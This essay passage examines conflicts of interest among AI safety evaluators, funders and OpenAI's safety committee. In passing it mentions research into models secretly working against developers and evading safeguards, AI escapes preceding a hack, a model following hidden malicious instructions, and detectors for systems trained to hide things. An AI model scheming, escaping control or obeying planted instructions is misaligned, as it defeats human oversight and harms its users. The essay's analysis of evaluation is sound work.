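In November OpenAI promised four evaluators deep access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Transluce's task is the most relevant to the problem of biased judgement, because it involves looking for tests that a company has failed to run on itself.

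Dai suggested putting such people inside an organisation by creating jobs dedicated to managing risk. Someone whose job is to object when the director is unfair would lose less by objecting than other staff would. One reader of Dai's essay described what can happen without such jobs. People who worried that efforts to enlarge the effective altruism community might do harm left when their concerns got nowhere, and more enthusiastic people replaced them. The reader said that these efforts had plenty of funding, while no money was available for criticising them.

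OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a version of the same idea. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier escapes that led up to the July hack.

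A risk manager looks for dangers in the group's own plans, so the job would have to change to address rivalry. The director could hire someone to find outside results that the group should adopt, and reward that person for each one that proved useful. That person would then benefit from a rival's success, unlike the rest of the group.

### The rivalries of funders and evaluators

Outsiders have interests of their own. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to be gentle. Goodfire's main audience, for instance, will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. An evaluator can also make its name by discovering something alarming, which is a reason to be harsh. Evaluators compete with one another too, so the head of one group may be fair to OpenAI but unfair to another group's way of testing it.

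A conflict of interest doesn't have to distort the result. The security company Gray Swan says that it funds its public safety ratings itself and controls their conclusions, but it has also developed new tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that an Nvidia model still came last in one of those ratings, following hidden malicious instructions in 94.3% of cases.

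People also carry loyalties from one job to the next. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He announced both moves openly and may have had excellent reasons. But a funder isn't a wholly neutral judge of an AI company's critics if its staff may later work for that company, or if its former staff already do.

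Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's non-profit board in September 2026 raised the same worry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He put the risk of irreversibly losing control of AI within three years at 15%. One critic, also formerly affiliated with OpenAI, replied that the connection had led both of them to behave with less integrity in the past. Others noted that Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI and had never disclosed it publicly. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and said that he owned no shares in the company. The critic who had pressed him about the agreement found his explanation reasonable.

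He will sit on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI while METR, which began as a project of the research centre he founded, assesses the company. That connection is a reason to expect goodwill between him and METR, and so perhaps too little friction, but not the unfairness that rivalry would produce.

Funders are more exposed to rivalry. A funder that has backed one research agenda for years has a stake in it much like the director's, and would look foolish if a project it had rejected solved the problem. It may also choose advisers who work on the agenda it knows best, and they would be judging either allies or their closest competitors.

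Excluding all of them would lose useful knowledge, since Li found that reviewers close to a subject were better informed as well as more biased. A funder could instead ask the director to list the flaws in the rival's paper, which she is unusually good at, and then ask someone outside the contest how much each flaw matters, without saying who found the flaws or whose paper it was. This keeps her out of the part of the judgement where her bias would do the most harm. It works well for flaws such as a missing control or a sample that is too small, but less well for her main complaint, that the other group tested its detector only on systems trained to hide things. How much that matters depends on what one expects of future AI, and few people who know enough to have an opinion are outside the contest.
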